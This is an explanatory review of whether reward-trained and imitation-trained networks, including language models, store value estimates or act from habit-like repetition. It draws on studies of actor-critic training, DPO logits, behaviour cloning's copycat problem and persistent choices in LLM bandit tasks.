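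In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm this way. The shared trunk turned each input into 64 numbers. One head used them to calculate action probabilities, and the other, the critic, used them to calculate a single value. Every update trained both heads and the trunk together. Deleting the critic would remove only the weights that combine the 64 numbers into one. The trunk, which training had adjusted to make the value easy to calculate, would stay in the deployed policy.

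McInroe and colleagues plotted the trunk's activity during three successful attempts to pick up an object, and situations with similar rewards lay close together. But they saw similar structure in a trunk with random weights when its input was a compressed code from another network trained only to remove noise from camera images. An untrained trunk that received raw images showed no such pattern. The arm also earned more reward as its gripper approached the object, so a network that encoded only distance could appear to encode reward. The plots are therefore weak evidence that the trunk had learned value from the critic.

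Developers can also add a value head to a language model. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports doing this when using reward to train Gemma 2, a family of Google language models, to play noughts and crosses. The head read the model's last layer. Removing such a head leaves in place any changes its errors made to the layers below. Those errors push the whole model to represent value unless the developer blocks them from reaching the lower layers, in which case the head can only use what the model already represents.

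Even an actor with a completely separate critic needs some information related to value. For example, to jump only the ditches it can clear, it has to distinguish narrow ditches from wide ones, though it needn't represent how much reward lies on the other side.

This difference matters when some situations are much better than others. Suppose the left and right buttons give rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 in a blue room, and 0.2 and 0.1 in a green room. With the same penalty as before, the best policy in both rooms is to press left 73% of the time. An actor that only chooses buttons can therefore treat the rooms as the same, but a critic has to distinguish them because the expected reward is about 0.97 in the blue room and 0.17 in the green one.

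A network might still represent how well a task is going if this helps it choose later actions. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* suggests that language models may contain neurons that predict value, meaning how likely the answer in progress is to be correct. Checking whether a network has such a representation requires examining its activity.

### Training without a learned critic

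Some methods never train a critic. Schmied and colleagues note that developers commonly get the baseline, which they subtract from the reward, either from a value function or directly from sampled rewards. Their study used both. Their button-choosing tasks had a fixed length, so for these they used the rewards the model went on to collect and needed no value head.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training language models to reason, uses the average reward of several answers to the same question as its baseline. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and a program gives 1 point to the two correct ones and 0 to the rest. The baseline is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The standard version of GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43, which gives advantages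 of about +1.73 and −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the model.

The average of 0.25 is an estimate of value because it estimates the current policy's expected reward on this problem. But it is used for only one update, and no network is trained to predict it. After training there is no critic to remove, and the policy's trunk was never shared with one.

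Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the scale of the reward. Suppose half the presses in a group are left presses that earn 1.0 and half are right presses that earn 0.9. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as they would be for rewards of 1 and 0. The size of the difference never reaches the actor, so nobody could recover the 0.1 gap from the finished policy, even if training included a penalty for diverging from a reference policy.

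### Reading a language model's logits as action values

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue in *From r to Q* that the logits of a language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) are already action values. DPO trains the model directly on people's preferences between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model or critic.

With tokens as the actions, a policy that has reached the best trade-off between reward and the penalty has probabilities of the form:

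π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ], where V(s) = λ × log Σ exp(Q(s, b) / λ)

Here Q is a "soft" value, which counts the penalty as well as the reward. A language model calculates its probabilities from logits with the same formula, so we can interpret its logits as Q, up to the factor λ. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that any language model is optimal for some reward function, though perhaps not a smooth or well-behaved one.

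For a policy that has reached this optimum, the log-ratio to the reference has a definite meaning too:

λ × log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is an advantage because it takes the token's reward plus the value of the resulting text and subtracts the value expected before the token. DPO trains these log-ratios so that their sum is higher for the preferred answer.

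Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea on a model with 2.8 billion parameters that they had trained to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, they altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The log-ratios changed mainly at the altered words, although people had only judged whole summaries. In another test, the model kept the five most probable partial summaries at each step instead of one. GPT-4 then preferred the model's summaries to the human-preferred ones 10 to 15% more often. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse.

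These results suggest that preference training can put useful information about individual words into the logits. The general claim about all language models is much weaker, because it would also hold for a network with random weights. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives the same correspondence from the chain rule of probability, which relates the probability of a text to the probabilities of its successive tokens.

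Suppose a model writes "red apple", "red car" and "blue car" equally often. Reward training might produce this behavior if all three answers earn the same reward and the model gets a bonus for variety. Its logit for "red" is then higher than its logit for "blue" by log 2, or 0.69, because two good answers start with "red" and one starts with "blue". A model trained only to imitate text containing the three phrases equally often would have the same gap. In both models, the logits for the first word reflect what can follow it, but neither model has to compute what follows when it writes that word.

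*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this reading to models trained only to predict text. It proves that the logits solve a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to find the reward that would explain a demonstrator's behaviour. The resulting rewards, summed over a whole answer, equal the log-probability of that answer plus a constant for the prompt. An answer that was common in the training text therefore gets a high "reward", so this reward is close to what value-free repetition would store.

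Whether such a number measures quality depends on who wrote the text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the result assumes near-optimal demonstrations. Li and colleagues report that their rewards can outperform reward models trained on human judgements, so competent text evidently teaches a model something about good answers. *LC-ERD* (2026) concludes that pretraining builds a reward function for the logical consistency of the data. That goes beyond the proof, which would apply equally to a model trained on bad arguments.

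The logits may also be a poor place to look for reward information. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares rewards read from a model's own probabilities with rewards from a linear head on its internal activity. Even when both use the same model, data and training objective, rewards from the probabilities tend to generalise worse, especially to unfamiliar data.

### What the policy cannot show about its reward

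Li and colleagues acknowledge that even complete knowledge of a demonstrator's policy wouldn't identify its true reward, because different reward functions can produce the same policy. The earlier example shows this if the agent has to open a door to reach either room. In one version, the blue room's buttons give rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the green room's give 0.2 and 0.1, and the doors give none. In another, opening the blue door gives 0.8 and the buttons in both rooms give 0.2 and 0.1. Every complete route gives the same total reward in both versions, so reward training with the same penalty leads to the same policy.

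Now suppose the buttons in the blue room stop giving reward. In the first version, the agent should switch to the green room. In the second, it should still open the blue door, because opening it gives a reward of 0.8 by itself. The frozen policy is identical in both cases, so it can't be right in both, even if the agent's input includes a notice that the blue buttons are now worthless. To respond correctly, the network would need some record of which events brought the reward, and the action probabilities it learned in training don't contain one.

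### Cached values or stimulus-response strengths

One view is that an actor's preferences are cached value in another form. Past rewards set them, they summarise those rewards in a few numbers, and a change in an outcome's worth doesn't affect them until the agent learns again. With a penalty, they also preserve the size of reward differences. Fox and Loewenstein add that policy-gradient learning requires value. If an action loses 1 point now and leads to 10 points later, the immediate reward would teach the agent to avoid it, so the update has to use the total that follows. REINFORCE, the simple algorithm Coddington and colleagues fitted to mice, estimates this total from the rewards the agent actually collects. In one-step problems like the two buttons, immediate reward and value are the same. Fox and Loewenstein think this has misled some researchers into regarding these methods as value-free.

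The opposing view is that an actor has only stimulus-response strengths. In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) propose direct policy learning as a minimal model of how animals learn from reward. Supporters argue that it explains most of the behaviour that researchers have attributed to stored values, with fewer assumptions. Fox and Loewenstein reply that a fair comparison should include everything the agent needs for learning. A basic policy-gradient agent has to remember a whole episode before it can update, while a value-based agent can learn after each step.

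That reply is stronger for an animal, which goes on learning, than for a frozen network. Fox and Loewenstein themselves say that a basic policy-gradient agent needs value to learn but doesn't store it for acting, and freezing the weights leaves only the part that acts. If that part was trained with a separate critic or with none, its training gives no reason to assume that it estimates reward when it chooses an action.

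Reward training lowers the actor's preference for an action when the outcome is worse than average, so the actor isn't an example of value-free repetition. Thorndike's law of effect is the closest match among the older theories. The cached-value account could still apply to a large network that also learned to estimate value, perhaps because it shared layers with a critic, if that estimate affects its choices.

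## Simulated and reinforcement-learning agents that develop habits

Simulated agents allow experiments that would be hard to run on rats. Researchers can train identical copies for different lengths of time, disable one part of a network or change a single item in its input. In several studies, agents trained by reward kept taking actions that no longer worked. The causes differed, and some fit none of the three accounts.

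### A network that learns the agent's usual behaviour

In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023), Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues built an agent from two recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. The control network chooses every action and learns from reward with the help of a critic. The default network is trained, without a reward term, to reproduce the control network's action probabilities. The control network is penalized when its action probabilities differ from the default network's.

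The penalty comes from minimum description length, a principle for summarising data. The best summary is the one that minimises its own length plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the data from it. Here the data is the agent's behaviour and the default network is the summary. The agent maximises:

expected reward − λ × [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

L(π₀) is the length of the default policy's description, and L(π | π₀) is the length of the corrections that turn it into the control policy. In practice, the researchers measure the corrections by the KL divergence between the two policies, so the default network is a reference policy that keeps learning. To keep L(π₀) small, they add noise to the default network's weights and train it to tolerate as much noise as possible, so it can encode only simple behaviour.

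Storing an action in the default network saves a correction each time the agent takes that action, so only frequent actions are worth storing. The control network has to supply the rare ones.

In one simulation, an agent moved through a grid of rooms to a goal indicated by a cue. The goal was in the top left on 90% of episodes and in the bottom right on the rest. After 30,000 episodes, the complete agent could reach the rarer goal from anywhere. With its control network disabled, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the top left. This behavior looks like a habit built by repetition, but a system that stored values and ignored the cue would also prefer the top left, where it had usually found reward.

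### Overtraining at a simulated lever

Moskovitz and colleagues also gave the agent a choice between pressing a lever, which gave a reward of 1 on half of trials, and "leisure", which always gave a reward of 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials they changed the rules, and after another 750 trials they measured how often the agent still pressed the lever.

The new rules had two versions. In the omission version, pressing the lever gave no reward and leisure gave either 0.1 or 1.1 with equal probability, so pressing meant giving up a chance of the larger reward. In the version labelled contingency degradation, pressing gave no reward and leisure still gave 0.1. This is closer to extinction than to the usual contingency degradation, because the agent didn't receive the lever's old reward without pressing.

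The longer the agent had trained, the longer it went on pressing after the contingency changed. Removing the default network weakened this effect.

The formula for training with a reference policy shows how the default network can keep the agent pressing the lever even when leisure earns more reward. Suppose the default network has come to press 99% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the value used in these simulations, the control network's best policy under the contingency-degradation rules is still to press on 97% of trials, because the reward for leisure is too small to offset the penalty for departing from the default. If the default network pressed only half the time, the best policy would be to press on 27% of trials. Under the omission rules, leisure is worth 0.6 on average, and the best policy is to press on only about 20% of trials even with the 99% default.

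These preferences wouldn't last, because the default network keeps copying the control network. If the default network caught up completely each time the control network settled, the agent would prefer leisure by the fifth round.

Some of the slowness probably comes from policy-gradient training rather than the default network, because this training is slow to change any actor that rarely tries the alternative. That may be why removing the default network weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it.

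### How close this is to value-free repetition

The default network is quite close to the habit system that Miller and colleagues proposed, and Kevin Miller worked on both models. Its error, the mismatch between its predictions and the control policy, resembles the action prediction error that Greenstreet and colleagues looked for in mice. Moskovitz and colleagues point out two differences. The default network learns from the control network's full set of action probabilities rather than only from the action taken, and the complexity penalty limits which habits can form and how fast.

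In Miller and colleagues' model, habits compete with goal-directed choices at the time of action, whereas here the control network always determines the action and the default network affects behaviour only through training. If developers froze the trained agent and deleted its default network, its behaviour wouldn't change, because the control network's weights would already encode the habit.

On a task with two options whose chances of reward drifted over 3,000 trials, the agent also tended to repeat earlier choices regardless of their outcomes, as rats do. A version without the default network did not. In a variant of the two-stage task, under some settings, the control network showed the pattern of a planner and the default network showed the pattern usually attributed to cached values. Because the default network outputs only action probabilities, this result is another reason not to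 infer stored values from that task.

These simulations are good evidence that a repetition-like process can make a reward-trained network inflexible, because removing the process shrank the effect. But they didn't include a devaluation test or keep the number of presses equal while varying the reward. They also used single-step choices, which can't show whether the agent forms action chunks.

In other agents, the "habitual" part is habitual in a different sense. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and goals in synergy*, trained a simulated robot whose policy network receives a compact code called an intention. For habitual behaviour, the code contains no information about a goal. For goal-directed behaviour, the agent works out which code should lead to a target observation. The same policy network turns either code into movements, and the networks that estimate value are used only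 in training. "Habitual" here means reward-trained behaviour without a specified goal, which isn't the same as behaviour that persists after devaluation. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) uses the same framework to train a habitual policy to match a goal-directed planner. This policy is a habit in the sense that it replaces planning, and its developers created it on purpose.

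### Habits that depend on the usual path

An agent can also become inflexible because it stops using information that it needs only when something goes wrong. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates this in a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which goal to reach. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location but has to remember the signal.

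A trained agent goes up at the start if the signal is green and down if it is purple, then takes the shortest path to the goal. After that first move it no longer needs to remember the signal, because being on the upper path means the signal was green. The researchers tested this by adding ice to the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one path to the other.

Agents trained with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, improved on the icy maze at first. They then got worse at it as they settled on their preferred paths, but still did well without ice.

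To check that the agents had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues gave the network the same recent observations twice, changing only the signal's colour, and compared its action probabilities. After 10,000 training steps, changing the colour strongly affected these probabilities in the top right cell, next to the goal. By 100,000 steps it had no effect there, while its effect at the starting position had grown. The network had learned to use the signal near the goal and later stopped using it there.

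The cause is known as policy confounding, because the policy itself creates the correlation between location and correct goal. While the agent follows its usual paths, reaching the green goal always earns a reward of 1. If someone placed the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, and both signals were equally common, it would earn an average reward of 0. A representation that contains only location can't distinguish these cases.

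This isn't a stale cached value in the usual sense, because neither goal's value has changed. Agents that store action values can still have this problem. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep network, coped well with the ice when it trained on its last 100,000 experiences, but its performance on the icy maze declined when it kept only the last 10,000. The smaller memory soon contained little except the agent's recent, very similar paths.

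Repetition contributes by making the agent's experience uniform, which changes which situations the network treats as the same. PPO's updates still depend on reward, so this isn't value-free repetition. More varied experience can help. PPO agents trained with random actions replacing 20% of their own could still handle the ice. But added randomness wasn't enough in another environment, where an agent had to collect a key before opening a door.

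Action chunking is harder to rule out. After the slide, an agent that relies on location should head for the goal on its new path, while an agent in the middle of a chunk should continue with its old moves. The colour test changed only the signal, so it doesn't show how much the later actions depend on location. Suau and colleagues cite earlier work that is closer to chunking, which showed that memorised action sequences can score well in Atari games that always start the same way and contain no randomness.

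Policy confounding could also make an agent fail a devaluation test. The agent will keep pursuing an outcome that has become worthless if the only sign of the change is something it learned to ignore on its usual path.

### Avoidance that outlasts its cause

Prasad (2027), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used PPO to train agents whose behaviour resembles psychological disorders. In the "anxiety" condition, an agent chose between two equally distant goals. The better goal was at the end of a corridor lined with lava. The other had an open approach but was worth only 15% as much. Ordinary agents went for the better goal 73% of the time, while agents that received a strong enough penalty whenever lava was in view never went for it.

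Prasad then removed the penalty and continued training. In five runs, the agents chose the better goal only 20% of the time on average, with a 95% confidence interval of ±39 percentage points. Those figures would result if one run recovered completely and the other four didn't recover at all. In a similar experiment, the short route to a goal had a shock and a long detour didn't. After Prasad removed the shock, the agents used the short route 20% of the time, with the same confidence interval.

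Other learned behaviours stopped once the bonuses that caused them ended. Some agents had learned to stay on a "drug" tile that repeatedly gave a bonus, and others to keep returning to a checkpoint. The difference is probably that an agent on the drug tile immediately stops receiving the bonus, while an agent that avoids the lava corridor never learns that the penalty has gone. The open route still earns that agent some reward, so its experience gives it no reason to change.

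Penalising the safe route, then gradually reducing the penalty to zero, changed the agents' behaviour. Afterwards, in the original environment, they chose the better goal 93% of the time in the lava task and used the short route 90% of the time in the shock task. Rewarding the agents for reaching the feared route didn't help, because they never went there to collect the reward.

Prasad describes the persistent avoidance as a self-reinforcing habit, but it doesn't require a habit in the devaluation sense, because a planner that still predicted a penalty in the corridor would avoid it too. So would an agent with cached values or an actor without them, since neither can learn that the corridor is safe without entering it. The results for the drug tile and the checkpoint count against value-free repetition as a general explanation, because those agents had also repeated their behaviour many times.

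The study's controls included agents without the penalty, agents with random numbers in place of some of the critic's inputs and agents with a bonus for novelty. These controls help show that the penalty caused the avoidance, but they don't test why it lasted. The treatment doesn't settle that either, because it lowered the reward for the safe route, gave the agents practice on the avoided one and let them learn that it was no longer penalised. A more informative control would place the agents in the corridor a few times without lowering the reward for the safe route. A few visits might be enough to change their behaviour if they were avoiding the corridor because of an outdated estimate, but they should need much more practice if repetition were responsible.

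### Testing whether the goal still controls the action

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports another kind of persistence in agents trained first on one goal and then on another. The agents continued to favour features of the first goal even when the second stage no longer rewarded those features. They also came to favour features shared by both goals more strongly, which limited how much they learned to value new ones. The study calls these preferences "values", but it infers them from the objects the agents pursue in unfamiliar situations. They could come from stored reward estimates or from action preferences that the second stage didn't change.

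*EVOKE* (2026) tests whether a policy's goal influences its choice of action by changing only the goal. Each of its 812 test pairs combines one situation and history with two goals that call for different actions. The starting policy chose correctly for both goals in only 19.5% of pairs. More than half of its errors were "habitual", meaning it chose an action suited to the other goal. Training on examples with altered goals more than doubled the success rate. The test doesn't show why the policy favoured one action, since either past reward or frequent repetition could have that effect.

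A direct devaluation experiment would need more controls. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes training one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer. The experimenter would then devalue an outcome, either in a separate phase or by telling the agents, and run an extinction test. Another test would check whether the agents still know which response earns which outcome.

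If strong habits are the cause, only the copy with long training should keep responding after devaluation, and it should still accurately predict the outcomes of its responses. Silencing the pathway from cue to response should make it sensitive to devaluation again. If weak goal-directed control is the cause, both copies should keep responding and predict outcomes poorly, and silencing the pathway shouldn't restore that sensitivity. The silencing test requires an agent whose habitual and goal-directed components can be distinguished, which may not be possible in an ordinary network.

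Long training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, so Schulz and Scheuber recommend a control given the same amount of training on neutral data. They leave value-free repetition out of the comparison because it makes the same predictions as their excess-habit account.

An agent that passes the devaluation test may still not be planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the successor representation, a stored prediction of which future states the agent will visit. The agent combines this prediction with the current reward in each state, so it can respond at once when pellets become worthless. But if the lever starts to lead somewhere else, the stored prediction is wrong and the agent has to relearn it. To distinguish such an agent from one that plans, the experimenter also has to change where an action leads.

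## Behaviour cloning and language-model training as learning by repetition

Value-free repetition describes behaviour cloning and next-token prediction much better than it describes reward training. The first two train a network to give high probability to recorded actions, regardless of their outcomes.

### Matching the demonstrator's frequencies

Both methods minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded actions. A recorded action adds little to this average if the network gave it a high probability, and a lot if the network gave it a probability near zero.

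Suppose a driver came to the same junction 100 times and turned left on 70 of them. If the network gives turning left a probability of *p*, the cross-entropy is:

−0.7 × log *p* − 0.3 × log(1 − *p*)

This is 0.69 when *p* is 50% and 1.39 when *p* is 99%. It is lowest, at 0.61, when *p* is exactly 70%. More generally, if f(a | s) is how often the demonstrator took each action in a situation, then:

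cross-entropy = entropy of f + KL divergence between f and π

Training can't change the entropy, which measures how random the demonstrator's choices were. The KL divergence is zero only when the policy's probabilities equal the demonstrator's frequencies, so training pushes the policy towards those frequencies.

This calculation does not use reward. If the left turn leads home and the right turn leads into a ditch, the clone with the lowest cross-entropy still turns right 30% of the time.

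### Comparison with the habit rule

Like Miller and colleagues' habit rule, a cross-entropy step strengthens an action regardless of its outcome. Both rules also settle near the proportion of occasions on which the action occurs. If a rat presses a lever on 70% of occasions, the average change in its habit strength H is α × (0.7 − H), so H eventually hovers around 0.7. The rules differ slightly in how much recent actions count. With α at 0.1, the last 20 occasions account for 88% of habit strength. Developers usually shuffle the training record, so early and late demonstrations count about equally.

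A more important difference is that the clone learns from someone else's actions. A rat that repeats a mistake strengthens its habit of making it, but a clone with frozen weights doesn't become more likely to make a mistake by repeating it, unless its earlier actions are still in its context.

The network also generalises, whereas Miller and colleagues' rule keeps a separate strength for each situation. Most long passages of text occur only once in a training set, which leaves no frequency to match, so the network has to combine evidence from passages it treats as similar. It can therefore "repeat" an action in a situation where nobody has ever taken it. Whether that makes sense depends on which situations it has learned to group together.

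Finally, the demonstrator's values shape the data. The driver usually turned left because home was that way. The clone learns to turn left without learning the reason, much as the repetition process in Collins's simulations picked up good choices from working memory.

### How a clone can pass a devaluation test

Suppose a demonstrator plays 1,000 rounds of a game. In 900 rounds coins earn points, and the demonstrator collects them. In the other 100, the screen shows a notice that coins subtract points, and the demonstrator leaves them alone. A network trained to predict the demonstrator's actions from the screen can lower its cross-entropy by using the notice. After training, it collects coins when there is no notice and ignores them when there is one. It has never received a reward, but it responds at once to news that an outcome has lost its value.

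Now suppose the demonstrator heard the news through headphones and the screen didn't show it. The network can't tell the two kinds of round apart, so it learns to collect coins 90% of the time in both. A clone's sensitivity to devaluation depends on whether the demonstrator responded to the news and whether the news was in the network's input.

Even when both conditions hold, the clone may make less use of the new information than the demonstrator did. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) trained networks to predict the choices of simulated players with a known decision rule. In one version, each player chose among four options with drifting payouts. The players picked the option with the highest learned value, apart from some random choices. The networks saw every earlier choice and reward.

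Xie then replaced each player's past rewards with another player's but kept the choices the same. The player's actual next choice became about eight times less likely on average (geometric mean) under the true decision rule. It became only 1.2 times less likely under a fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and 1.1 and 1.6 times less likely under two smaller networks.

The networks could rely on past choices because a player who follows value usually stays with the same option for a while. A Llama model trained without seeing any rewards gave the actual next choice a typical probability of 62%. With rewards, the probability was 68%, and guessing would give 25%. The rewards therefore improved the model's predictions only slightly, although they determined almost everything the players did.

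The swapped histories were unusual because they could show a player sticking with an option that gave poor rewards, but a devaluation test creates the same kind of conflict between an agent's past behaviour and new information. The size of the effect also depends on the task. When players searched a grid for rewards, Llama's response was about half the size of the true response. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) likewise found that language models trained on human choices use different information in different tasks.

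### Copying the previous action

Robotics researchers had already met an extreme form of this problem, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They illustrated it with a car at a red light. Suppose the demonstrator brakes for 50 steps, then accelerates for 50 steps when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action is right at every step except the one where the light changes. It is nearly perfect by cross-entropy, but when it drives the car itself, it starts out braking and never accelerates.

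Wen and colleagues suggest that this happens when a demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can recover the earlier ones from its input. The input needn't include those actions directly, since two successive camera images show whether the car is moving. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that imitators commonly learn to extract this kind of information.

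To look for copying, Wen and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations of six simulated movement tasks, giving each policy the current and previous observation. They then trained another network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the policies' actions were easier to predict than the demonstrators'. The prediction error was about 3 times smaller for a simulated runner and 38 times smaller for a humanoid. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward, and some of the trained runners never started moving.

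Giving policies a longer history often improved their predictions of demonstrations they hadn't seen, but made them worse at the task. This failure isn't overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) attributes it to a shortcut from the history to the next action. In its example, a demonstrator brakes on seeing a pedestrian, while a copycat policy brakes late or keeps going.

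A copycat's behaviour looks like value-free repetition, but a rat's habit builds up as the rat acts, while the copycat's weights stay the same. The copycat repeats an action because that action is visible in its input and the demonstrator usually continued what it was doing.

Later work shows that policies can also depend too little on what they have just done. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a robot's previous action predicted its next one. Older policies that output a single best movement were more predictable than the demonstrators, as Wen and colleagues had found. Diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually removing noise from random ones, were typically 10 to 100 times less predictable on this measure. Training them to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones made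 them more like the demonstrators and more successful.

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 diffusion policies in simulation, with histories of up to 80 steps. Long histories did much less damage when the network design was suitable and there were enough demonstrations. Policies with long histories failed mainly because they handled objects badly, and rarely because they forgot where an object had to go. Agarwal and colleagues add that nobody has rigorously tested how far the older explanation applies to diffusion policies.

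### A button repeated up to 100 times

When language models act as agents, their context also includes their earlier actions. Schmied and colleagues tested whether how often an action appears there affects what Gemma 2 models do next. Their prompt described a room with ten coloured buttons that gave different average rewards, and asked the model to get as much reward as possible. It then listed 2 to 10 random presses with their rewards. The researchers repeated the last press in the list up to 100 times and calculated the probability the model assigned to each button.

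A choice counted as "greedy" if it was the best-paying button so far, and as "frequent" if it was the most common button in the history but not the best-paying one, so another button had always paid more than the frequent one.

The 2-billion-parameter model chose the frequent button 96% of the time and became more certain with more repetitions, whereas the 27-billion-parameter model chose it only 14% of the time and became less certain. The larger model's main weakness was greediness. In ordinary play with ten buttons, it tried about 65% of them in 50 presses, then stayed with the best it had found.

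Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2-billion-parameter model with reward, letting it write out its reasoning before each press. For histories with at most ten repetitions, the share of frequent choices fell from 70% to 35%. Most of that drop went to buttons that were neither frequent nor greedy, which rose from 8% to 35%. That leaves about 30% for the greedy choice, the highest-reward button, up from 22%. Some of the other choices may have been useful exploration, but the model had not simply switched from choosing the most frequent button to choosing the most rewarding one.

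The bias remained strong when the history contained many repetitions. This may be because each training episode lasted only 50 presses, so the model was never trained on a history with 90 or 100 repetitions of one button.

### Does the bias come from pretraining?

Schmied and colleagues note the resemblance to copycat policies and suggest that frequency bias is an artefact of supervised pretraining. This is plausible, since repetition is common in text and a model can often predict the next word by continuing a pattern. But their experiments don't isolate pretraining as the cause:

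- Every model they tested had gone through further training to follow instructions, which could have created or changed the bias.
- The 27-billion model had also learned by predicting text, and it mostly escaped the bias. Pretraining alone is therefore not enough to produce it in every model.
- Reward training reduced the bias, but this doesn't show where it came from. Practice on the same task with good demonstrations might have reduced it too.

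In another experiment, they created 32,000 episodes of play by an algorithm that favours buttons with high average rewards or few previous presses, then trained the 2-billion-parameter model to predict the algorithm's choices with ordinary cross-entropy. The trained model performed about as well as the algorithm, so supervised learning can produce sensible exploration when the demonstrations contain it. They don't report whether this model still had the frequency bias. A direct test would be to give the same repeated histories to models of several sizes, before and after instruction training.

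Models can also fail to use what they have worked out for reasons other than repetition. When asked to calculate the algorithm's scores before choosing, the 27-billion-parameter model identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time.

### Learning values from the context

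Other experiments suggest that text prediction also teaches models to compare rewards. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, gave four language models five slot-machine tasks. In the training phase of each task, the machines appeared in fixed sets, mostly pairs, and the prompt listed the payouts of the chosen machine and the others. The models then chose between new combinations of machines without feedback. They picked the better-paying machine 77% of the time when the prompt had only listed the payouts, and 73% when it had also stated which payout in each set was higher.

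The new combinations help separate the effect of a machine's value from the effect of how often the model has chosen it. In one task, the four pairs of machines paid about $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. A model that went by how often it had chosen each machine would choose the $18 machine over the $21 one, because it had usually chosen the $18 machine as the better of its pair. When the better machine from one pair was matched with the worse machine from any pair, this model would always choose the former, while a model that always chose the higher payout would do so 62.5% of the time. The four language models did so 72% of the time with the plain list, which is much closer to 62.5% than to 100%.

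The figure rose to 93% with the added comparisons. Counting choices doesn't easily explain the increase, since the comparisons only modestly changed the models' choices in training. The models seem to have learned how good each machine was relative to the one it was paired with, as people often do.

Hayes and colleagues found that a rule like Q-learning described the models' choices well. The best-fitting learning rates were about 0.5 for outcomes that confirmed the model's expectations and 0.2 for outcomes that contradicted them. A rule with unequal rates like these tends to repeat earlier choices. None of the rules they compared included a separate tendency to repeat, so some of the apparent weaker learning from contradictory outcomes could be repetition.

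They also tested gemma-7b, which had been trained only to predict text. In the task with the $15 to $36 machines, it chose former winners 61% of the time with the plain list and 91% with the comparisons. With the plain list, the activity of 19% of the units in its last hidden layer followed the difference in average payout. This is preliminary evidence from one model, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining teaches only repetition. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) also uses Q-learning to model the choices and internal activity of Llama.

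Both tendencies could come from the same training. Text describes people who carry on as before and people who switch to whatever has brought more reward, and a model that can recognise both patterns will predict text more accurately. The small Gemma model may be worse at recognising when the switching pattern applies.

### Persistence in later models and agents

Larger models released in 2025 still stick with early choices. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets 100 times. Each planet gave gold on a quarter of visits, so preferring either one brought no advantage. With the least random settings, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90 to 97% of runs. They switched after only 3 to 9% of unsuccessful visits.

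Wang and colleagues fitted a value-learning rule and concluded that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. But that rule can't easily produce the models' persistence, since they stayed with the same planet after at least 91% of failures. Wang and colleagues capped β, which determines how reliably the rule chooses the higher-valued option, at 5, and the estimates reached the cap. If gold counts as 1, the chosen planet's value stays around 0.25. If the other planet's value is 0, the rule with β at 5 stays with the chosen planet only about 78% of the time.

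A higher cap or a tendency to repeat choices regardless of reward might close this gap. Wang and colleagues didn't include such a tendency, though they suggest adding one. Reward clearly affected the models, which mostly chose the better planet when one gave gold on 75% of visits and the other on 25%.

Making a model's word choices more random doesn't necessarily make it explore more. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, found that Mixtral, an earlier open model, usually settled on one of two buttons that gave the same average reward. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, barely changed this. The model did explore more when they shifted its internal activity in a direction associated with uncertainty.

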